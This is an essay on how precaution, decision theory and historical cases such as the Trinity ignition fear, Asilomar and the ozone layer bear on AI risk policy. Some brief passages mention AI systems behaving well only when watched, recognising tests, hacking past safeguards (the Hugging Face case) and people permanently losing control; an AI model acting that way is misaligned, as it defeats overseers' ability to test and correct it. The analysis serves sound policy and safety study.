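*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) contains a simple model of the resulting error. Suppose that each of 1,000 planets has a 50% chance of a catastrophe, and that intelligent observers appear after only one catastrophe in ten. Observers will then exist on the roughly 500 planets that escape and on about 50 of the others. Only 9% of historians on those 550 planets will find a catastrophe in their past, although the true risk was 50%. If nobody ever survives a catastrophe, no historian will find one.

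Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to estimate how often natural disasters wipe out whole regions of space. If these disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so such disasters probably happen less than once in a billion years. The method doesn't work for a technology that has no natural equivalent.

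Survivorship bias hides only disasters that kill everyone, though. If inventions often came close to ending humanity, we would expect to know of several that had accidentally killed a tenth or a third of all people, and we know of none. That is fair evidence that ordinary inventions are not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence about a technology whose first serious failure might kill everyone. Even after a hundred safe inventions, Laplace's rule puts the risk from the next one at about 1%.

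### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that would fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer crossed the country by train to discuss this with Arthur Compton, another leader of the bomb project. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought such a reaction very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The project exploded its first bomb in July 1945 without that measurement.

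Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in a secret report the following year:

1. The fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy.
2. Very hot air loses energy as X-rays, and these escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them.
3. Since the rate of fusion was unknown, they assumed one that was almost certainly too high.
4. Even so, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature.

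The margin was smallest at about 100 billion degrees, where losses were around 1.6 times gains. Wiescher and Langanke note that bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees. Teller and his colleagues still wanted experiments, and in the early 1950s scientists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rate with a new accelerator and found that it was lower than the report had assumed.

The physicists were right that the first nuclear explosion would not ignite the air, and checking took them little effort. But the most reassuring measurements came years after the explosion, and no one had a well-founded probability of ignition. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts the story that Compton would have stopped the project if the risk had been above about three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* finds no calculation that could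 have produced such a figure. In an interview for Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had been completely certain that the air would not ignite. Yet in an article for the public, Bethe (1946) called the concern "very well taken" and agreed that it needed detailed examination. Going ahead was justified because the physicists had an argument that included a safety margin and that other physicists could check.

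In 1954, physicists from the same laboratory badly underestimated another bomb. They expected the Castle Bravo test to release the energy of about five megatons of TNT, but it released 15. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces the mistake to lithium. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6, which the physicists counted as fuel. They left the rest, lithium-7, out of their model, but it also fed the explosion. The fallout reached ships outside the calculated danger zone and people living on nearby islands.

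*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses mistakes like this to argue that very small calculated risks deserve suspicion. If one in 1,000 safety reports that declare an accident impossible contains a serious flaw, and the accident happens in one in 1,000 of the flawed cases, the real risk is one in a million. This correction matters only for tiny estimates. It would barely change Carlsmith's 5%, but it is a good reason not to believe a calculation that the risk from AI is practically zero.

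### Biologists pause their own research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten others publicly asked biologists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they had assessed the risks.

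About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They decided that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the suspected danger. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being. In 1976 the American government turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the next few years as evidence accumulated. In one test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus.

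The precautions delayed some experiments by several years, and laboratories had to pay for special facilities. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it. But the delay was short enough that by 1982 patients were using human insulin made by modified bacteria. No known epidemic has come from this kind of research. The precautions probably did little to prevent one, since governments later dropped most of them for ordinary experiments and no disaster followed.

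Asilomar is still encouraging, because researchers used the pause to work out which experiments were dangerous and then lifted the restrictions they no longer needed. It would be harder to repeat with AI. A small profession that depended on public grants could agree to pause, but companies competing for enormous profits may not. AI systems might also behave well only because they are being watched, a problem the biologists did not have with bacteria.

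### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and break up in sunlight. This would release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while many other countries did little.

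The US National Academy of Sciences then repeatedly revised its forecast of eventual ozone loss, from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982, and 2% to 4% in 1984. In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly 40%. A year earlier, a sceptic could reasonably have said that the scientists kept changing their minds and that the danger was shrinking. The forecasting models had left out chemical reactions on the surface of ice particles in polar clouds, much as the Bravo physicists had left out lithium-7.

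In September 1987, before scientists had finished proving that CFCs caused the ozone hole, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase them out. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated the protocol's costs through 2060 at $235 billion and its benefits at $459 billion, not counting health benefits. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, and CHE (2013), an American environmental health network, cites estimates that action since 1987 will prevent 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

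Ozone loss turned out worse than forecast, so the uncertainty was no reason for calm. Molina and Rowland were right about how chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, and that was a better guide than the changing estimates of how much would be lost. But governments had advantages they may lack with AI. They could measure the ozone, chemical companies could develop substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, and the damage came slowly enough for people to see it and change course.

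### How often were alarms false?

Four cases can't show whether early warnings are usually right, and people who write about them tend to pick the memorable ones. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined more cases in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of overreacting.

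Only four cases counted as false alarms, meaning that regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone loss |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
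| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. Hansen and colleagues concluded that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

That conclusion is too strong. Most of the 88 cases came from books and articles by a few critics, so they are not a sample of all precautionary measures. The critics had reason to choose their best examples, which might make false alarms look too common, but the list also misses any overreaction that nobody wrote about, which would have the opposite effect. It omits the rules that followed Asilomar, although they would be an obvious candidate for an overreaction.

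The standard of proof also favours the regulators, because harmlessness is very hard to prove and cases without a clear answer are classed as unsettled rather than as false alarms. Counting only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms raises the share of false alarms from one in 22 to one in eight. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that some of the "real" risks were not well established. He argued that Hansen and colleagues had treated deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and doubtful statistical links as causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

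Even a perfect classification would show only whether each risk existed. A real risk can be so small that a ban does more harm than good, and the study did not compare the costs and benefits of all 88 measures.

The swine flu case shows how caution can do harm. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and scientists thought another pandemic was due, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the programme because of a rare nerve disease. The disease affected roughly one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The pandemic never came. The programme cost over $120 million, and lawsuits probably added about $100 million.

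One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer. Officials worried that distributing it would then take too long, as it had in 1957. They may have been right about the delay, but their decision not to wait exposed millions of people to the vaccine's risks before anyone knew whether the danger was real.

### When caution cost more

The strongest evidence against caution comes from nuclear power. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, because countries would otherwise have burned more coal and gas. After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, Germany shut down about half its nuclear capacity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) found that coal plants and imported electricity mostly filled the gap. They put the cost of the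 switch at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because dirtier air killed more people. Only a government that greatly overestimated the danger of nuclear accidents would have thought the shutdown worthwhile.

It is harder to say how much caution harmed the United States. Hansen and Tickner note that electricity companies had lost interest in nuclear power before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By late 1975 they had postponed 122 of 191 planned plants and cancelled nine, largely because of high interest rates and weak demand for electricity. Safety rules may also have made plants more expensive, so caution may have been part of the economic problem. Germany's case is clearer because its plants were already running.

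Genetically modified crops have had a similar history. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that, on average, the crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% and cut pesticide use by 37%. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated the same year that a decade's delay in approving Golden Rice, a crop meant to reduce vitamin A deficiency, had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India. They assumed that the rice was ready, and other researchers blame much of the delay on trouble breeding varieties that grew well.

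Hansen and Tickner left genetically modified organisms among the unsettled cases. Another chapter of the same report, quoted by The Nature Institute, raised the concern that weak safety standards could make the crops "a late lessons case in the making". The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that eating these crops was riskier than eating ordinary ones. If that is right, the caution has led to lost harvests and poorer health. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can identify which children would otherwise have kept their sight.

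These cases are a serious warning against stopping AI, because if AI can speed up medical research, a long halt could also lead to many deaths. They are only weak evidence against alignment work, since research on safer reactors or better crop tests would not have caused these losses.

### Warnings about earlier AI models

People have also predicted dangers from earlier AI models. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released smaller versions first and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. Companies have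 since released much more powerful models, and civilisation has not collapsed.

Scott Alexander argues that someone who says a danger may arrive at the next step has not made a false prediction each time it doesn't. He is replying to people who conclude that they can ignore the next warning because the earlier dangers didn't arrive. In his story, a doctor warns that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug might be unsafe, but the patient takes it and feels fine. The doctor is equally worried about 250 and then 500, and the patient is fine each time. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

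The warnings should still lose some force, and a calculation shows how much. Suppose there are ten possible doses. A worried doctor is 90% sure that at least one is lethal, and thinks each is equally likely to be the first lethal dose. A relaxed doctor also considers each equally likely to be the first, but is only 10% sure that any of them is lethal.

| Safe doses so far | Worried doctor: some later dose is lethal | Worried doctor: the next dose is lethal | Relaxed doctor: some later dose is lethal | Relaxed doctor: the next dose is lethal |
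|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Each safe dose makes both doctors less sure that the drug is dangerous. But the worried doctor should become more afraid of the next dose, because if the drug is harmful, there are fewer doses left in which the harm could appear. The relaxed doctor has little reason to change his advice. Similarly, a string of safe AI models can't settle the argument between people who started with very different views.

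The doctor in Alexander's example also has an easier case to make than people who worry about AI. Almost any drug is lethal in a large enough dose, but the two sides disagree about whether AI has such a threshold. The calculation also depends on there being only ten doses. If the doctor adds another dose whenever the patient survives, no result can count against him. People who warn about AI should say which capabilities they expect to be dangerous, and how much safe experience with those capabilities would change their minds.

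The two warnings also addressed different problems. OpenAI was worried about misuse and used the staged release to watch for it, which delayed a model with few commercial uses by nine months. The open letter called for a pause because developers could not understand or reliably control their systems, and this is still largely true. Neither is much of a test of what would happen if a system became able to take and keep control.

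### A danger that can respond

None of the earlier technologies could work against the people trying to control it. Chlorine atoms, for example, behaved the same way after governments signed a treaty. Bacteria are a somewhat better comparison because they can evolve resistance to a drug, but they can't understand the plans made to control them. AI systems can already act against a safeguard in ways its designers did not intend, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face. A precaution that works on a passive hazard may therefore fail against a capable AI system, even if engineers have tested it thoroughly.

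The fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere is the closest match to misaligned AI, because nobody could have corrected the error. But the physicists knew from theory which two quantities to compare, and wherever they were unsure, they could assume the more dangerous value. More hopefully, AI developers may see weaker systems misbehave first, as biologists could learn from harmless bacteria before working with dangerous ones, whereas the atmosphere would either have caught fire or not.

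Too much caution can also do irreversible harm, such as the deaths caused by the extra coal Germany burned in place of nuclear power. But a country can usually change an overly cautious policy later, whereas people who permanently lost control to an AI system could not correct the mistake.

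## Starting now, waiting or slowing down when the future is unclear

If people can reverse a policy but not the disaster it is meant to prevent, they have a reason for some caution. But this doesn't establish how much caution they need, or whether it should mean more research, a delay or a ban. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when nobody trusts the probabilities, and these can lead to different choices.

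### Rules for choosing without good odds

Suppose a government can let AI companies carry on as they are, pay for a large programme of alignment research, or halt work on superintelligence. Alignment may turn out to be easy, hard but solvable with enough research, or impossible to solve in time. The table gives invented scores for how each option would turn out in each case, from 0 for a catastrophe to 100 for the full benefits of AI.

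| Option | Easy | Hard but solvable | Not solvable in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Research | 98 | 80 | 0 |
| Halt | 30 | 30 | 30 |

To use expected value, the government must estimate the probabilities. If it estimates 70% for "easy", 20% for "hard but solvable" and 10% for "not solvable in time", research scores about 85, carrying on scores 70 and halting scores 30. A rough estimate is enough to favor research over carrying on, because research scores higher whenever "hard but solvable" is more than a fortieth as likely as "easy". The choice between research and a halt depends much more on the estimate. If "easy" and "hard but solvable" keep their relative odds, a halt becomes the best option once the chance of "not solvable in time" passes about 68%.

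*Maximin* ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Here that is the halt, which never scores below 30. The economist John Harsanyi objected that anyone who lived by this rule would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it a terrible rule for regulators in general, but thinks it attractive under any of four conditions:

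1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst cases are improbable, but so bad that preventing them is worth the cost anyway.
3. Very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
4. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

Under the first three, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may well lead to the same choice as maximin. Maximin makes a difference mainly under the fourth, Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests that AI may raise problems of this kind. He is unsure what regulators should do about them, and describes the end of the paper as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

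The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin for a narrower set of cases. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he borrows three conditions from John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes they can't accept. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, discuss this as a precautionary principle specifically for catastrophes. Gardiner also requires the danger to be realistic. Hopster, who applies the principle to climate change, says all scholars in the debate seem to accept this condition.

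Superintelligence fits two of Rawls's conditions fairly well, since nobody has reliable odds and extinction is unacceptable. The condition that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum is much more doubtful. A healthy person in a rich country might happily give up what AI could add to her life, but someone with an incurable disease might not. A halt also has to guarantee that minimum. If it drove the work into secret laboratories, its worst score would be 0 too, and maximin would rank the three options equally.

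Some versions of the precautionary principle are stricter than Gardiner's and require regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do much harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that such a principle is paralysing because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A regulator who must avoid all risk could neither permit AI nor forbid it, since a ban could prevent AI-designed medicines from saving lives. A more modest version only rules out uncertainty as a reason for inaction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces this version to early warnings that people disregarded. It easily supports alignment research, but it is too weak to support a halt to AI development without further argument.

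*Robust decision making* is a method for finding a plan that does acceptably well across many possible futures. One way to compare plans is to measure how far each falls short of the best option in each future. In the table, research never falls more than 30 points short, while carrying on can fall 80 short and a halt 70. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains that analysts using this method test plans against hundreds of futures and look for the conditions in which each plan fails. Plans that depend on a single forecast tend to stall because people can't agree on the forecast, or fail because it was wrong.

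Once the analysts know where a plan fails, they can improve it. Research fails in the right-hand column, so the government might add tests to detect early if alignment was not going to be solved in time, and prepare to halt in that case. The method still depends on judgement about which futures to include and what counts as acceptable. If the government insisted on a score of at least 25 in every future, only the halt would pass. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer policies that suit any estimate of the risk, and choosing them involves the same kind of judgement.

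### Is it too early to start?

For years, the usual objection to alignment work was that it was premature. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski later argued that talk of distant dangers might distract people from near-term misuse of AI.

*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published by MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argued that if the problem is easy, "we lose very little by starting early", and if it is difficult but solvable, we lose much by starting late. It said the reason to begin was that useful research was already possible, not that anyone was sure when advanced AI would arrive. This is a good reply if early research is useful, but people who start early on a hard problem might work on the wrong part of it.

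*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) uses the term "nearsightedness" for the difficulty of foreseeing which work will turn out to be useful. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that developers build another kind, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought that research on a specific danger might therefore be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

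Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. A group heading in the wrong direction gains most by finding out soon. Training helps people for the rest of their careers, and an hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in order, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this last consideration because he did not know how many years of sequential work the problem would need.

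In 2014 Ord recommended building up people and money first and leaving most of the specialised research for later. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. His own median date for transformative AI is now 2038, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026). The expected date has hardly moved, but it is now 12 years away instead of 26. Researchers can also experiment on language models that did not exist in 2014. By Ord's reasoning, specialised research should now have a much larger share of the effort.

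The objection that alignment work is premature has also lost some force because sceptics now expect advanced AI sooner than they used to. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord recalls that "long timelines" once meant no sign of AGI for 30 years, if it came this century at all. Many people who hold long timelines today expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which is about as long as it takes to found a research field and train the people to run it.

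### When early work pays: an invented example

Even if early research turned out to be mostly irrelevant, it might be worth doing because it costs little compared with the possible loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that early alignment work costs 1, that the problem has a 20% chance of being hard, and that failing to solve a hard problem would cause a loss of 100. Suppose also that fully relevant early work would halve the chance of that loss.

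1. Without early work, the expected loss is 20% of 100, or 20.
2. Fully relevant early work reduces it to 10, a gain of 10 for a cost of 1.
3. If only part of the work carries over to the systems that companies actually build, the gain is that part of 10. At 30%, for example, it is 3.
4. The work therefore pays for itself if more than a tenth of it carries over.

The answer changes as follows when the numbers do.

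| Change to the example | Gain if the work is fully relevant | Share that must carry over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10% |
| Chance of a hard problem is 5% | 2.5 | 40% |
| Chance of a hard problem is 2% | 1 | 100% |
| Loss is 1,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Work cuts the chance of loss by a tenth, not a half | 2 | 50% |
| Work costs 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Chance is 5% and work cuts it by a tenth | 0.5 | Never pays |

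A sceptic can therefore believe there is some danger and still reject early work, if she thinks a hard problem is fairly unlikely and doubts that research would help much. Counting all future generations makes the loss so large that it can justify almost any research, even research with a negligible chance of being relevant. The less extreme rows are more useful for a real decision.

Nobody knows how much of today's work will carry over, but past work gives some evidence. The 2016 warning that systems would exploit their rewards has carried over well to language models, which hardly existed then, but older worries about machines that take instructions absurdly literally have not. A tenth does not seem a demanding standard for research on general features of training, but it may be for a technique that fits only one company's current model.

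Even if early alignment work is worth its cost, the same money might do more good later. Suppose later work would be fully relevant but might come too late. Early work is then better only if the share of it that stays relevant is larger than the chance that later work would arrive in time. If 10% stays relevant, it makes sense to start now only if that chance is below about 10%. If 60% stays relevant, it makes sense to start now unless the chance is above about 60%. In practice, society can fund both, and the later researchers will need someone to train them.

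The chance that a project finishes in time depends on the whole range of dates when transformative AI might arrive. *Broad Timelines* uses a forecast by *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, which gives a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three. Ord, who wrote *Broad Timelines*, gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that needs five years, such as a book, keeps about 80% of its expected value.

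He also warns that governments can't use this uncertainty to justify whichever date suits them. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of a nearby town shouldn't ignore the risk just because the volcano may stay quiet. She also shouldn't wait until the experts are sure, because by then it may be too late to do much except flee.

### Keeping choices open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a development is irreversible, such as flooding a valley, there is an extra reason to delay it. People may learn in the meantime that they want to keep the valley, which they can't do once it is flooded. Economists call the value of waiting in such cases *option value*.

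For AI, option value favours holding back a system that people could not recall or control, but it doesn't favour holding back research in the same way. A government that delays a release can still release the system next year, but if it delays research, it loses a year in which people could have learned something. If each step of the research depends on the one before, no amount of later funding can make up the lost time.

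Information is worth most when it could change an expensive decision. If the government in the invented example could find out in advance whether the problem was hard, it would pay for early work only in the 20% of cases that needed it, and save 0.8 on average. That is small next to an expected gain of 10, so there is little point in waiting for proof before starting cheap research.

Now suppose the government is considering a long pause in AI development, which also halves the chance of loss but costs 8. If the government doesn't know whether the problem is hard, the pause is worth 10 minus 8, or 2. If it knew and paused only when the problem was hard, the expected value would be 8.4. The information is therefore worth 6.4, eight times as much as it was for research.

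Real tests are sometimes wrong, but one that gives the right answer nine times in ten is still worth about 4.9 to a government considering the pause. If a test misses half of the hard cases, perhaps because an AI system recognises the test and behaves well, it is worth only about 1.6. So a government that dislikes pauses should want good alignment tests as much as one that favours pauses, and research that improves the tests may be worthwhile even if it never makes a system safer.

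### Unpredictability as a reason to slow down

Many people conclude that nobody should build superintelligence until it is better understood. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. On this view, developers have to show that a system will be safe, even if critics can't show how it would cause harm.

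Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, including limits on computing power and on research into better algorithms. An international authority would have to monitor anyone who owned more chips than a set threshold, which they suggest could be as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. They choose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would need once researchers had found more efficient methods. Their argument for a ban therefore relies on near certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone, despite uncertainty about how it would be developed.

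Ord is far less certain of disaster but also wants superintelligence banned for now. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because development resumes automatically when a pause ends, while a moratorium stays in force until society decides to lift it. He points out that even a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths. He also thinks building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it.

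Governments that want better evidence before they act face the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues explain that AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. By the time the evidence is good, the systems it describes may be out of date. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such measures are still voluntary.

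A partial answer is to decide now what to do if particular evidence appears. For example, a company might promise to strengthen its safeguards before releasing any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a promise lets people agree on the response even if they disagree about how likely the danger is.

Unpredictability makes even these agreements harder to reach. Mengesha describes experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a catastrophe. When nobody knew how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even though the players understood the danger and preferred to cooperate. Each player had less reason to expect the others to contribute, and so less reason to contribute. AI companies that disagree about when a model becomes dangerous are in a similar position. Mengesha proposes a public register in which companies and governments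 would file their plans in advance, so that each could see what the others intended.

### What a delay might cost

People also die while they wait for superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 if medicine could keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Under these assumptions, if the only choice were to launch at once or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

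Most people would prefer to wait until the risk was lower, so Bostrom also calculates how long the wait should be. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. A year's delay lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year and lose an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about two points. The best delay is therefore only about eight months. The table gives some of his other results.

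| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety research moves fast, and often pointless if it moves very slowly. These figures are calculated as if superintelligence were ready to launch, which it isn't. In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. He finds that it is usually best to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully releasing it.

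The results depend heavily on how much people value future years and how many years superintelligence would add to their lives. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best option in the table is to launch now. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before it, the best option in the same model is to wait 29 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, the highest acceptable risk when choosing between launching now and never launching would fall from 97% to 33%.

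The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born, as Bostrom acknowledges. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted future people and found that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. The two papers are compatible, but they show that the right delay depends at least as much on whose lives matter as on any forecast about AI.

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström objects that even people alive today would reject the bargain. He thinks most would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept a substantial chance that AI kills everyone by 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery comparison is weak on this point because a patient consents to her own operation, whereas superintelligence would affect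 everyone, including people who had not consented.

Bostrom's warnings about how a pause could go wrong are more useful to governments than his figures. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones. It might exempt the military or push AI development towards less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, leading to a dangerous leap in AI when it ended. Enforcing the pause could also make governments more authoritarian. Bostrom sees fewer of these problems when a company uses its lead over rivals to take extra precautions, but leads are now only a few months long.

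Rivals make it hard for one company or country to pause alone, but they are less of an obstacle to an agreement that all of them can check. Ord expects the United States and China to take such an agreement more seriously as the danger becomes easier to see. He recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union cut some of their bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side could photograph them. This shows that negotiators can be inventive, but they may not find a method that works for AI, because chips are smaller and easier to hide than bombers. Racing ahead is also dangerous, because a country might attack first if it expected a rival to use AI to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

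### How Anthropic has handled the uncertainty

Anthropic says it does not know how hard alignment will be, and *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes a portfolio of research for three possibilities. If alignment is easy, existing training methods may be nearly enough, and the company can concentrate on misuse and AI's wider effects. If it is harder, a great deal of science and engineering could still prevent a catastrophe. If it is close to impossible, Anthropic wants to find strong evidence of this and warn the world against building dangerous systems.

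Some research is useful in all three cases. For example, a test for deception can confirm that an easy method works, show engineers what to repair, or provide evidence for a warning. But a warning is useful only if someone acts on it, and in the worst case Anthropic would have to stop and persuade its competitors to stop too.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. There were earlier signs of this reasoning. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had already allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without such safeguards, which he regards as a relaxation of its commitments.

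Critics thought the company had abandoned the promise that set it apart. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns against. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI will destroy humanity, and Max Tegmark, who fears that it may.

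Anthropic has a point, because a single company that paused for six months would probably delay superintelligence by much less than that. But if every leading company reasons this way, none of them will stop. A unilateral promise also gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, and gives governments an example to turn into law. METR judged that the risk from Anthropic's models is low mainly because their abilities are limited. If that is right, the company gave up its promise shortly before the years in which it was most likely to matter. A promise to pause whenever the other leading developers did the same would have met most of Anthropic's objection.

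### Investments that pay off either way

Governments can also prepare without settling on a date for the arrival of advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which RAND published in April 2026, compares AI forecasts to military planning. Defence planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Language models drafted most of the paper, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.

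The report considers the common argument that preparing too little would be much worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, governments will have hired experts and built testing laboratories early, which would not be a disaster. But the report warns that this argument could justify almost any spending. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people don't attempt as a result.

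Its solution is to separate measures that are useful in any scenario from those that make sense only on a particular timetable. In every scenario, governments should pay for technical expertise, tests of AI systems, records of how fast AI is improving, and international meetings where officials can coordinate. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if transformative AI is coming soon, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense mainly if it isn't.

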